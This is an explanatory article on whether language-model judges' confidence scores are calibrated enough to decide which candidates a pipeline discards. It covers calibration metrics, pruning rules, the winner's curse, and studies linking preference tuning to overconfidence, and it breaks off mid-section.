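# Can a judge model's confidence be trusted to decide which options to discard?

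## What is a judge model's confidence, and how do pipelines prune on it?

A judge model is a language model that scores an output or picks the better of several, usually from another model, such as a chatbot's answer or one step of a proof. Developers use judge models because human ratings are slow and costly, and because open-ended tasks have no answer key that a simple program could check against. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters in over 80% of comparisons, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. The practice has since spread far beyond ranking chatbots.

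A judge model's verdict is its decision, such as "A is better" or "the claim is supported". Leaderboards only count verdicts, but many newer systems act on them. These pipelines generate a batch of candidates, ask a judge about them, and prune the ones that come out worse, which means doing no further work on them. Pruning saves computation but does harm when the verdict is wrong, so a designer would like to know how likely each verdict is to be right. The judge's confidence is supposed to be that probability.

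### Scoring one output or comparing two

A pointwise judge scores one output at a time. A pairwise judge compares two outputs and chooses between them. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines the pairwise judge as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns the index of one response, though many prompts also allow a tie. Answer formats also vary. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used pairwise judges that gave only a verdict, judges that scored each response, and judges that chose from a five-step scale running from "A much better" to "B much better".

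Pointwise scoring is cheap. Eight candidates need eight scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons. The price is coarseness. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 different values, with identical scores in 66.5% of comparisons between similar candidates. On 7,000 matched pairs, showing GPT-5 both responses at once cut the ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Agreement with the reference labels, counting a tie as half right, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. (The pairs included 500 easy controls, which flatter both figures somewhat.)

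Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, found the same clumping in three smaller judges: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. On a 0–100 scale, these judges used 33 to 37 of the 101 values, mostly multiples of five, and the scale was equivalent to only about 7 to 12 equally used levels. Ties matter for pruning because a pipeline that must drop one of two tied candidates picks at random, so the judge contributes nothing to that choice. Pairwise judging has its own weakness, position bias, which is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.

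### Three signals for one verdict

Suppose a pairwise judge compares responses A and B and decides that A is better. There are three common ways to attach a confidence to that verdict, and *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied all three to the same task. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

*Stated confidence*, also called verbalized confidence, is a number or phrase that the judge writes out. Tian and colleagues prompted the judge to pick the better output and give a confidence score from 0 to 100 and an explanation. If the judge writes "90", the pipeline reads it as 0.90. With other prompts, the judge gives a rating from 1 to 5, or directly gives the probability that output A is better than output B.

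*Token-probability confidence* comes from inside the model. Before a language model emits a token it computes a number, the logit, for every token it could emit. The softmax function turns the logits of the two verdict tokens into probabilities. With a logit of 14 for A and 11 for B:

$$p(A) = \frac{e^{14}}{e^{14} + e^{11}} \approx 0.95$$

The two probabilities depend only on the gap between the two logits, which is 3 here. The confidence is the larger probability, 0.95. Papers also use the terms "logit confidence" and "logprob confidence."

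*Agreement confidence* is the share of repeated runs that give the same verdict. The pipeline sends the same prompt ten times, with some randomness in the sampling. If 8 of the 10 verdicts are for A, the confidence is 0.80. Radharapu and colleagues tried between 5 and 30 samples and settled on 10, which takes ten times the computation of a single run.

So a single verdict carries confidences of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80, and none of these is a mistake. The stated number is generated text. The token probability measures how strongly the model favours one token at one position in its output, and the agreement share measures how stable the verdict is across repeated runs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the signals are not interchangeable and that a model can do well on one and badly on another.

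Token probabilities need particular care when the judge reasons before it answers, as more and more judges do, because the written reasoning has usually determined the verdict by the time the judge reaches the verdict token. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this effect on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In pairwise ranking on the benchmark RewardBench, the average standard deviation of the verdict distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 when GPT-4o answered at once and 0.002 when it gave a brief explanation first. With a deviation that small, nearly every verdict has a token probability close to 1, whether it is right or wrong.

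A pointwise judge scores each candidate separately, so a score of 85 estimates a candidate's quality but not the probability that it is better than one scored 80. The gap between the two scores can serve as a rough proxy for that probability. Wang and colleagues also compute something closer to it by treating each score as a distribution over the possible score tokens and calculating how often a draw from one distribution would exceed a draw from the other.

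Training shapes all of these signals, and one stage of it comes up repeatedly in what follows. Preference tuning trains a model on judgements of which response is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model that predicts those preferences. Finally they adjust the language model so that its responses earn high reward, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, drops the separate reward model and trains on the preference pairs themselves. For a prompt $x$ with preferred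 response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant that governs how closely the model keeps to its start. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Neither RLHF nor DPO includes a term that compares the model's probabilities with how often its answers are correct.

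### Calibration and discrimination

A judge is calibrated if verdicts given with confidence $p$ are right a fraction $p$ of the time. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Checking calibration requires verdicts for which the right answer is known. Each verdict has a confidence $p_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if wrong.

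The usual way to check calibration is to sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten bins of width 0.1, and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. If a judge is calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal. Judges' points often fall below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. The diagram alone does not show how many verdicts each bin holds, so a large gap may be based on only a few cases.

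Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It averages the gap over the bins and weights each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ of the $N$ verdicts fall in bin $m$, with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_m$. A perfect score is zero. The result depends on the bin edges, and because it uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether the judge is over- or underconfident.

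The Brier score does without bins and takes the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the score has an advantage over ECE. A judge can get an ECE near zero by giving every verdict the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, but the Brier score reaches its minimum only when the probabilities match the true frequencies.

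Discrimination is a separate property: whether right verdicts get higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\left(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

AUROC counts ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only the order of the confidences matters, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the AUROC.

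A judge's confidence can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly between right and wrong verdicts, or the reverse, as two small examples show. In both, the judge gives ten verdicts, seven right and three wrong. The flat judge attaches 0.70 confidence to every verdict. The inflated judge attaches 0.99 to its right verdicts and 0.95 to its wrong ones.

| | Flat judge | Inflated judge |
|---|---|---|
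| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average confidence | 0.70 | 0.978 |
| ECE (ten equal bins) | 0 | 0.278 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.271 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

For the flat judge everything lands in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.70, so the ECE is zero. There are 7 × 3 = 21 ways to pair a right verdict with a wrong one. All 21 are ties, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The inflated judge also fills a single bin, but its average confidence there is 0.978 against an accuracy of 0.70. In all 21 of its pairs the right verdict has the higher confidence. (Finer bins that separated 0.95 from 0.99 would put its ECE at 0.292, a small instance of the dependence on bin edges.)

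The flat judge scores better on both ECE and the Brier score, but no confidence threshold can separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones, because a pipeline accepts either all ten or none. With the inflated judge, a threshold of 0.97 keeps the seven right verdicts and rejects the three wrong ones, but finding that threshold requires labelled examples. A designer who treated the judge's confidences as accurate probabilities and set the threshold at 0.90 would act on all ten verdicts.

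### Where pipelines prune

Tree search is the most obvious example of pruning on a judge's scores. *PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen et al., 2026) describes the common loop, in which the search generates several possible next steps, a judge scores them, and a controller decides which ones to pursue. From the scored set, called the frontier, the controller typically keeps the K highest-scoring candidates (top-K) or every candidate above a fixed score. Beam search applies top-K at each level of the tree. It extends K partial solutions by one step each, scores the results and keeps the best K.

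Qian and colleagues give an example from Game24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. The numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8. Suppose the judge gives 82 to the step that leaves 7, 8 and 12, 80 to the step that leaves 7, 8 and 2, and 76 to the step that leaves 4, 7 and 1. Only the last can still succeed, since 7 − 1 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. Top-2 pruning discards it for scoring six points below the top step, and the search uses the rest of its budget on two dead ends.

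In best-of-n selection, a model samples n complete answers to one prompt, the judge scores each, and the pipeline returns the one with the top score. It discards all the others after a single round of judging.

Knockout comparison discards candidates over several rounds. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) pair the candidates off, let pairwise judges decide each match by vote, and advance only the winners. A field of n candidates needs n − 1 matches. A strong candidate can go out early if it draws a difficult match, although Guan and Du report that this was rarely a concern in their tests, where the judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. *Joint Consistency* (2026) contrasts knockouts with methods such as Elo ratings, which use comparisons to score each candidate without eliminating any. The chemistry system in *From What to Why* (2025) runs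 knockouts at a larger scale, cutting 5,000 candidate reaction conditions to 50 through repeated head-to-head votes by a panel of agents. If a vote is tied, the side with the larger summed confidence wins.

Developers also prune training data. Gondara and colleagues had judges score 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts. They kept the response DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest for each prompt, then fine-tuned a smaller model on only the best 10, 25 or 50% of those responses.

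Few of these designs use the judge's confidence. The chemistry system uses it only to break ties. Top-K search, best-of-n, the knockout and the data filter use only scores or verdicts, so they treat a narrow win the same as a large one. A pipeline that prunes on confidence discards the loser only when the judge's confidence, or the score gap used in its place, exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it keeps both candidates, or sends the case to a stronger judge or a person.

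The condition matters because a discarded branch is rarely reconsidered. Some search methods only postpone weak branches. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, balances a branch's estimated value against the need to explore, so a branch with a poor early score can still get another visit. Pruning removes the branch, and Qian and colleagues note that no later work in that run goes through it unless the controller happens to generate it again or the same action turns up from another state. Because the run never generates the steps that would have followed, it also never collects the evidence that would have exposed the judge's mistake. Best-of-n and knockout selection may keep rejected answers in memory, but they never look at them again. Rejected training examples are easier to recover because they stay on disk, but a team that wants to use them has to train the model again.

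## What must a confidence score get right before it is safe to prune on?

How sure a judge must be before a pipeline discards an option depends on the ratio of the computation spent on keeping a useless option to the loss from discarding a needed one.

### When discarding pays

Let $c$ be the cost of working further on an option, and $V$ the loss if the pipeline discards an option it needed. An option is needed if the task succeeds with it and fails without it. Let $q$ be the probability of that. Keeping the option costs $c$ in either case. Discarding it costs $V$ with probability $q$ and otherwise nothing, so the expected cost is $qV$. Discarding is therefore cheaper when

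$$qV < c, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{c}{V}$$

If $V = 100c$, the pipeline should keep an option that has only a 2% chance of being needed. This rule is a special case of the expected-cost rule for choosing between two actions in Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. In Elkan's example, it can be rational to refuse a large credit card transaction that is probably legitimate.

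Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. Keeping a needed option still incurs the cost $c$ of working on it, but it is easy to count as free because it is the right decision. That mistake changes the threshold to $c/(c+V)$. This hardly matters at $V = 100c$, but at $V = 2c$ it gives a threshold of 33% instead of 50%.

The threshold also varies within one search. Cutting a branch near the root saves the work of searching its whole subtree, so $c$ is larger there and a larger $q$ is acceptable.

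### Three probabilities that are easily taken for q

Judges seldom estimate $q$ itself. Their scores usually stand for one of three other probabilities:

- confidence in a verdict, the probability that "A is better than B" is right
- the probability that an option is the best of all the candidates
- the probability that a partial solution can still succeed, whatever its rivals do

Suppose a search has four branches, each with an independent 80% chance of success. Confidence that one branch is better than another should be 50%, and each branch has a 25% chance of being the best. Yet $q$ for each branch is the chance that it succeeds while the other three fail, which is $0.8 \times 0.2^3 = 0.64\%$. At $V = 100c$, the pipeline can discard one of the four. After that, $q$ for each remaining branch rises to $0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 3.2\%$, and the pipeline should keep all three.

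A confident verdict can also be a poor reason to discard the loser, even when the verdict is right. Say branch A has a 60% chance of success and branch B has 50%. A judge could be correctly certain that A is more promising. But if the branches succeed or fail independently, B succeeds where A fails in 20% of cases, so discarding B loses an expected $20c$ to save $c$. This problem doesn't arise when the candidates are finished answers and exactly one is correct, because if A is correct with probability 0.995, B's chance is at most 0.5%.

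A series of confident wins also does not establish that an option is the best. If a candidate has a 90% chance of beating each of nine rivals, its chance of being the best of the ten can be anywhere from 10%, if no two of its possible losses can occur together, to 90%, if they all occur together.

The probability of success must be defined separately from validity. Qian and colleagues call a step valid if at least one completion below it passes the final check. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) studies process reward models, which are trained to score the intermediate steps of a solution. It defines the probability of success as the chance that a particular language model, continuing from the partial solution, reaches a correct answer. In the Game24 example, the step that leaves 4, 7 and 1 is valid, but a weak model might reach 24 from there only half the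 time. Park and colleagues point out that a process reward model receives no information about which language model will continue the solution, so one score cannot be accurate for all of them.

*Global Thresholding and Multiple Pass Parsing*, a 1997 paper on parsing sentences, distinguished a phrase's own probability from the probability that it belongs to the correct full parse. The second probability also depends on the surrounding words, and the parser could not compute it quickly while it was still building the parse. A judge model has much the same problem when it scores a first step.

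Losing the best option did little harm in one machine translation system. In *Beam Search Strategies for Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag and Al-Onaizan (2017) pruned a Chinese–English system hard enough to change 22% of its sentences, and translation quality stayed about the same. A sentence usually has several good translations, so another can usually replace the top-scoring one. If a puzzle has only one solution, pruning that solution leaves no correct answer to find.

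### Accuracy in the last percentage point

Even a judge that does estimate $q$ has to be accurate in a very narrow range. With $V = 100c$, the right decision depends on whether $q$ is above or below 1%. A judge that rounds its stated confidence to multiples of five cannot report any value between 95% and 100%.

Miscalibration in this range barely changes the expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, 100 of them with confidence 0.995. If 95 of those 100 are right and the other 900 verdicts are perfectly calibrated, the confident group adds at most $0.1 \times 0.045 = 0.0045$ to the ECE, which would pass for excellent calibration. But if each wrong verdict discards a needed option, the true $q$ in that group is 5%, ten times the 0.5% implied by the judge's confidence, and each discard loses an expected $5c$ to save $c$.

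Ten-bin ECE can hide more than this because its top bin runs from 0.9 to 1. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) gives an example from an image classifier whose average gap in that bin was only 2.15%. Most of the images had confidence above 0.98, where the gap was small, so the average hid a large gap between 0.9 and 0.96. Gaps in opposite directions within a bin can also cancel.

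Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, argue that a gap at confidence $p$ should be compared with the implied error rate, $1-p$. Their calibrated size ratio adds $1/(1-p)$ for each wrong verdict and divides the total by the number of verdicts. Calibrated confidence gives a ratio of about 1. The 100 confident verdicts above give $(5/0.005)/100 = 10$, so a calibrated judge would need ten times as many verdicts to make that many errors. They also prove that if at least one of $N$ predictions is wrong, confidences can be assigned so that the ECE is below $1/N$ while the ratio is arbitrarily large.

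A low ECE limits the damage, but only weakly. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) show in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that the loss from acting on a forecast at a fixed threshold exceeds the loss from the best possible use of that forecast by at most the ECE. In pruning, this loss is in units of $V$, so an ECE of 0.02 allows an excess loss of up to $0.02V$, or $2c$, per option, while a pipeline that never pruned would lose only $c$.

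Rossellini and colleagues propose checking calibration over ranges of probability, because a decision depends only on which side of a threshold the forecast falls. For pruning, the relevant range is from 0 to $c/V$. The developer needs to know what fraction of the options the rule would discard are needed, and measuring this takes many labels. If none of 300 such options is needed, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If one is needed, establishing the same bound takes a sample of about 470.

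The cutoff score need not equal the desired probability. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple statistical method, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme, and recommends finding by experiment which score corresponds to the desired probability. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested a cutoff chosen without that step. They accepted GPT-4-turbo's verdicts on summaries whenever its confidence was at least 0.9, aiming for 90% agreement with people, but only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data reached that target. GPT-4-turbo is long superseded, but newer pruning methods, including the one Qian and colleagues published in 2026, still fit their cutoffs on labelled tasks.

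### Four pruning rules

Some pruning rules use only the order of the scores, and others use their values. Order-preserving recalibration can help only rules that use the values, because it applies the same increasing function to every score and so leaves the ranking unchanged.

| Rule | What it discards | What it depends on | Effect of order-preserving recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold | Options below a fixed score | Score values | Can change the decision |
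| Top-k | All but the k highest scores | Order | None |
| Score gap | Options that trail the leader by more than a margin | Differences between scores | Can change the decision, unless all scores shift equally |
| Pairwise knockout | The loser of each comparison | Which side wins | None |

Of the four, only an absolute threshold can apply the $c/V$ rule directly, provided the score is a calibrated estimate of $q$. *Not Worth Another Token* (2026) describes a research agent in which a small trained model predicts a keep probability for each proposed search query, and the agent pursues the queries above a threshold. If none passes, the agent keeps the top-scoring query. This fallback depends only on how the queries rank, so it still works if every prediction is too low.

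Top-k pruning doesn't need calibration, as Park and colleagues note for best-of-n and beam search. But Freitag and Al-Onaizan complained that a fixed beam processes candidates far behind the best while dropping others that are nearly as good. With k = 3, the rule discards the fourth candidate even if its $q$ is 15%. Recalibrating with isotonic regression, which fits a step function, can affect even top-k because it may map different scores to the same value, creating ties.

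Values matter again once the pipeline uses the scores to choose k. If each continuation succeeds independently with probability $p$, Park and colleagues show that the number needed for a probability $C$ of at least one success is

$$n = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. For a 99% chance of success, a score of 0.5 calls for 7 continuations. If the true probability is 0.2, the pipeline needs 21, and with 7 its chance is only 79%.

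A score-gap rule still works when the judge overrates every option by the same amount. (Freitag and Al-Onaizan call theirs "absolute threshold pruning", although it measures the distance from the best score.) In the Game24 example, the three steps score 82, 80 and 76, and only the last one works. A margin of 5 discards it and a margin of 10 keeps it. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change either result, but halving every score shrinks the gap from 6 to 3, so even a margin of 5 keeps the working step. The margin therefore has to be fitted to the judge in use. Qian and colleagues do this by recording, on tasks with known solutions, how far the best valid step scores below the top-scoring step.

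Knockouts need verdicts that are right more often than not, on every pair the bracket might produce. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, consider $N$ candidates, each correct with probability at least $p_{\mathrm{gen}}$, and a judge that picks the correct one from any mixed pair with probability at least $p_{\mathrm{comp}} > 0.5$. If the majority of $K$ independent comparisons decides each match, then

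$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le (1-p_{\mathrm{gen}})^N + \lceil \log_2 N \rceil\, e^{-2K(p_{\mathrm{comp}}-0.5)^2}$$

The first term covers the case where no candidate is correct, and the second covers a correct candidate losing in one of the rounds. With 16 candidates, getting the second term under 5% takes 55 comparisons per match if the judge is right 70% of the time and 14 if it is right 90% of the time. The bound is conservative, so fewer may be enough. Chen and colleagues also analyse a league, which ranks candidates by their average win rate. A league can still select a correct answer when the judge is consistently wrong about one pair, whereas in a knockout that mistake may eliminate the only correct answer.

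### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose three options are equally good, and the judge's scores for them have independent random errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be 0.85 points too high on average, because it belongs to the option with the largest upward error. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The corrected simulations in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) show that the overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart.

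Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. If the true values of $K$ candidates have standard deviation $s$ and each score has an individual error with standard deviation $e$, both normally distributed, the top score overstates its candidate's value by

$$(1-h)\sqrt{s^2+e^2}\;\kappa_K, \qquad h = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

on average, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. With $s = 3$ and $e = 4$ points, the overstatement is 3.3 points for 4 candidates and 5.7 for 16. Errors that all the candidates share don't contribute, since they raise or lower every score together.

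The same selection effect makes options at the bottom of the list better on average than their scores indicate, so measured gaps are too wide. In this example $h = 0.36$, so a measured gap of 10 points corresponds to an expected true gap of 3.6. Multiplying the gaps by $h$ corrects this bias, which matters for score-gap and absolute-threshold rules. Unless some scores are noisier than others, the correction can't improve a top-k choice, because the order stays the same.

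Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best. The final version's score exceeded its accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The scores came from answer keys, not a judge, so the noise came from the small number of questions. In a separate check with 16 questions, shrinking the measured advantages reduced the average overstatement from 5.0 points to 0.6. But over whole runs, none of the more cautious acceptance rules they tried beat keeping the top scorer.

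Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a test with 512 grade-school maths questions and 32 sampled answers to each, of which about 21% were right. A perfect grader found a correct answer for 77.2% of the questions. Flipping 10% of the grader's verdicts at random lowered that figure to 53.1%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%. The figure falls because the grader approves wrong answers along with right ones. If only one of the 32 answers is right, a grader with a 10% error rate will probably approve it, but will also approve about three wrong ones on average.

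Real judges' errors are not purely random, and a large search can find answers that the judge overrates. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) shows that, in the simplest model, picking the top-scored answer from a judge whose scores correlate 0.5 with true quality yields half the gain of using a perfect judge. In a synthetic test with exploitable flaws and 4,096 candidates, a judge with about that correlation achieved only 32% of the perfect judge's gain.

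### How errors compound

In a tree search, the needed option has to survive every round of pruning. If each of ten independent decisions keeps it with probability 0.99, it survives all ten with probability $0.99^{10}$, about 90%. If the judge's confidence is 99% for each decision but the true probability is 90%, the chance of surviving all ten falls to $0.9^{10}$, about 35%.

With $V = 100c$ and one option discarded per decision, ten discards save $10c$. At 99% reliability the expected loss is $9.6c$, so pruning roughly breaks even. At 90% the expected loss is $65c$. Reliability here must be measured for the whole decision. If only one option is needed and a round discards seven options that each have a 1% chance of being the needed one, that round loses it 7% of the time.

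Correlated errors raise average survival but concentrate the failures on certain tasks. If the 10% of errors always fell on the same tasks, 90% of tasks would get through ten decisions without an error. In a milder case, half the tasks are easy, with 99% reliability per decision, and half are hard, with 81%. Average reliability is still 90%, but average survival is 51%, with 90% on the easy tasks and 12% on the hard ones. Running the same search again on the hard tasks will mostly fail again. Without any assumption about how the errors are related, ten decisions at 99% reliability guarantee at least 90% survival, but at 90% reliability survival could be zero.

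Correlation between repeated judgements of the same pair is more harmful, because voting can't correct an error the judgements share. Suppose a judge has a systematic weakness on one pair and picks the right answer only 40% of the time. A majority of 11 votes is right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%. Guan and Du take the vote among verifiers that each examine a different aspect of the answers, which may help if their mistakes have different causes.

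Qian and colleagues work out how far apart two options must be for repeated scoring to distinguish them. They assume a judge's average score for an option can be off by up to $L$ points in either direction, however many times it scores the option. If the true gap between two options is $2L$ or less, the biases can cancel it exactly, so the scores look the same whichever option is better. Their elimination rule, which allows for bias in both the scores and the error margins around them, needs a true gap of more than $4L$. With a bias of up to 5 points on a 100-point scale, no number of repeated scores can reliably separate options 10 points apart, and the rule is certain to work only for gaps above 20.

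## Does preference tuning make models overconfident?

Overconfidence is one of the shared errors that repeated scoring can't remove, and researchers have long suspected that post-training contributes to it. Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. It usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference tuning comes next, and many recent models then go through further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

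In nearly every published comparison, post-trained models are more overconfident than their base versions. Preference tuning contributes to this, but estimates of how much differ among the few studies that measured each training stage separately. In some of them, instruction tuning contributed at least as much.

### The first measurements

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known with two reliability diagrams, which compare the probability GPT-4 gave to each option with how often that option was right. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark in 57 subjects. The ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. The diagrams show the model only before and after the whole of post-training, so they can't show which stage increased the error. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had seen similar overconfidence in an RLHF model in 2022, and largely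 removed it by adjusting the temperature.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, examined the training stages separately and attributed the loss of calibration to instruction tuning. They trained LLaMA-7B on either Alpaca, which a GPT model wrote, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote, then measured ECE on next-word prediction, factual recall and MMLU. Full training on Alpaca harmed calibration most, and the harm grew with each pass over the data. OpenAssistant did less harm, and after one pass on it the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original. Zhu and colleagues suspect that diversity explains the difference, because Alpaca was generated from only 175 seed tasks and many of its examples are similar.

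RLHF barely changed the Alpaca-trained model's ECE over three passes. But this was a weak test of whether RLHF harms calibration, because the run used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights alone. The same paper shows that LoRA limits the damage to calibration during instruction tuning. The run also started from a model that was already overconfident, and its preference labels came from GPT-4. The result shows that light RLHF need not make an overconfident model worse, but full preference tuning could still harm the calibration of a well-calibrated model.

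### Later tests of each stage

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite. They measured agreement confidence over 50 answers to each question, treating answers with the same meaning as identical. They ran more than 650 tests on Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many post-trained models were overconfident.

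To find out which training stage caused the miscalibration, researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with instruction tuning, and one with instruction tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

Written reasoning also worsened calibration, sometimes by making models underconfident. Base models that reasoned before answering maths questions were underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples. For example, if the right answer makes up 60% of the samples on every question, accuracy is 100% but average confidence is 60%. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on a harder set of competition-style problems.

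*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) used token probabilities to measure confidence on multiple-choice questions. Four post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had an ECE between 14% and 20% before the paper's retraining method reduced it. For one of them, a version of Llama 3.1 8B from the open Tülu 3 project, the paper also plotted ECE at the pretrained, instruction-tuned and DPO stages, and the DPO model was heavily overconfident.

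These four models are not a fair sample. Xiao and colleagues chose them because they were poorly calibrated, and left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent. Their main comparison also lists Vicuna-7B as an RLHF model, but the paper's appendix describes it as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which is supervised training. Vicuna's ECE of 14% is therefore evidence that a model can become badly overconfident without any preference tuning of its own.

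Huang, Li and colleagues give the most detailed account of the stages in *The Alignment Paradox* (September 2026). They asked successive versions of several models 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. The Tülu 3 versions of Llama 3.1 8B give the cleanest comparison because their answers stay about three tokens long throughout. The last column below shows confident errors as a share of all confident answers.

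| Training stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Errors among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Instruction tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that the number of confident errors grew almost 14-fold. But the number of confident right answers also grew, nearly fourfold, so the error rate among confident answers roughly tripled. That rate matters more to a pipeline that acts only on confident verdicts. It rose by about four percentage points with instruction tuning, another four with DPO and two with the last stage. In this series, instruction tuning and preference tuning contributed about equally to the increase.

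If three tokens have an average probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of only $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$, so an error rate above 5% does not by itself prove overconfidence. The counts are also rough, since different tables in the paper give 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the same base Llama model on the same number of questions.

A second series, built on Mistral-7B, shows how answer length can distort such counts. The base model made 186 confident errors, the instruction-tuned model made 13, and the DPO model made 655. The drop to 13 is misleading because the instruction-tuned model answered in sentences of about ten tokens, and ordinary variation in wording pulled the average probability below the 0.95 cutoff. With the cutoff at 0.80, it made 1,473 confident errors, compared with 1,341 for the base model.

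### DPO and SimPO from the same starting point

Comparing published versions of a model leaves some doubt, because the stages differ in their data and length as well as their method. Huang and colleagues therefore also ran preference tuning themselves, starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct and training for one pass on 3,000 preference pairs. They compared DPO with SimPO, a variant that drops the reference model. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token and asks the preferred response to beat the rejected one by a fixed margin $\gamma$:

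$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens. Since nothing in this loss ties the model to its starting point, one might expect more drift than with DPO.

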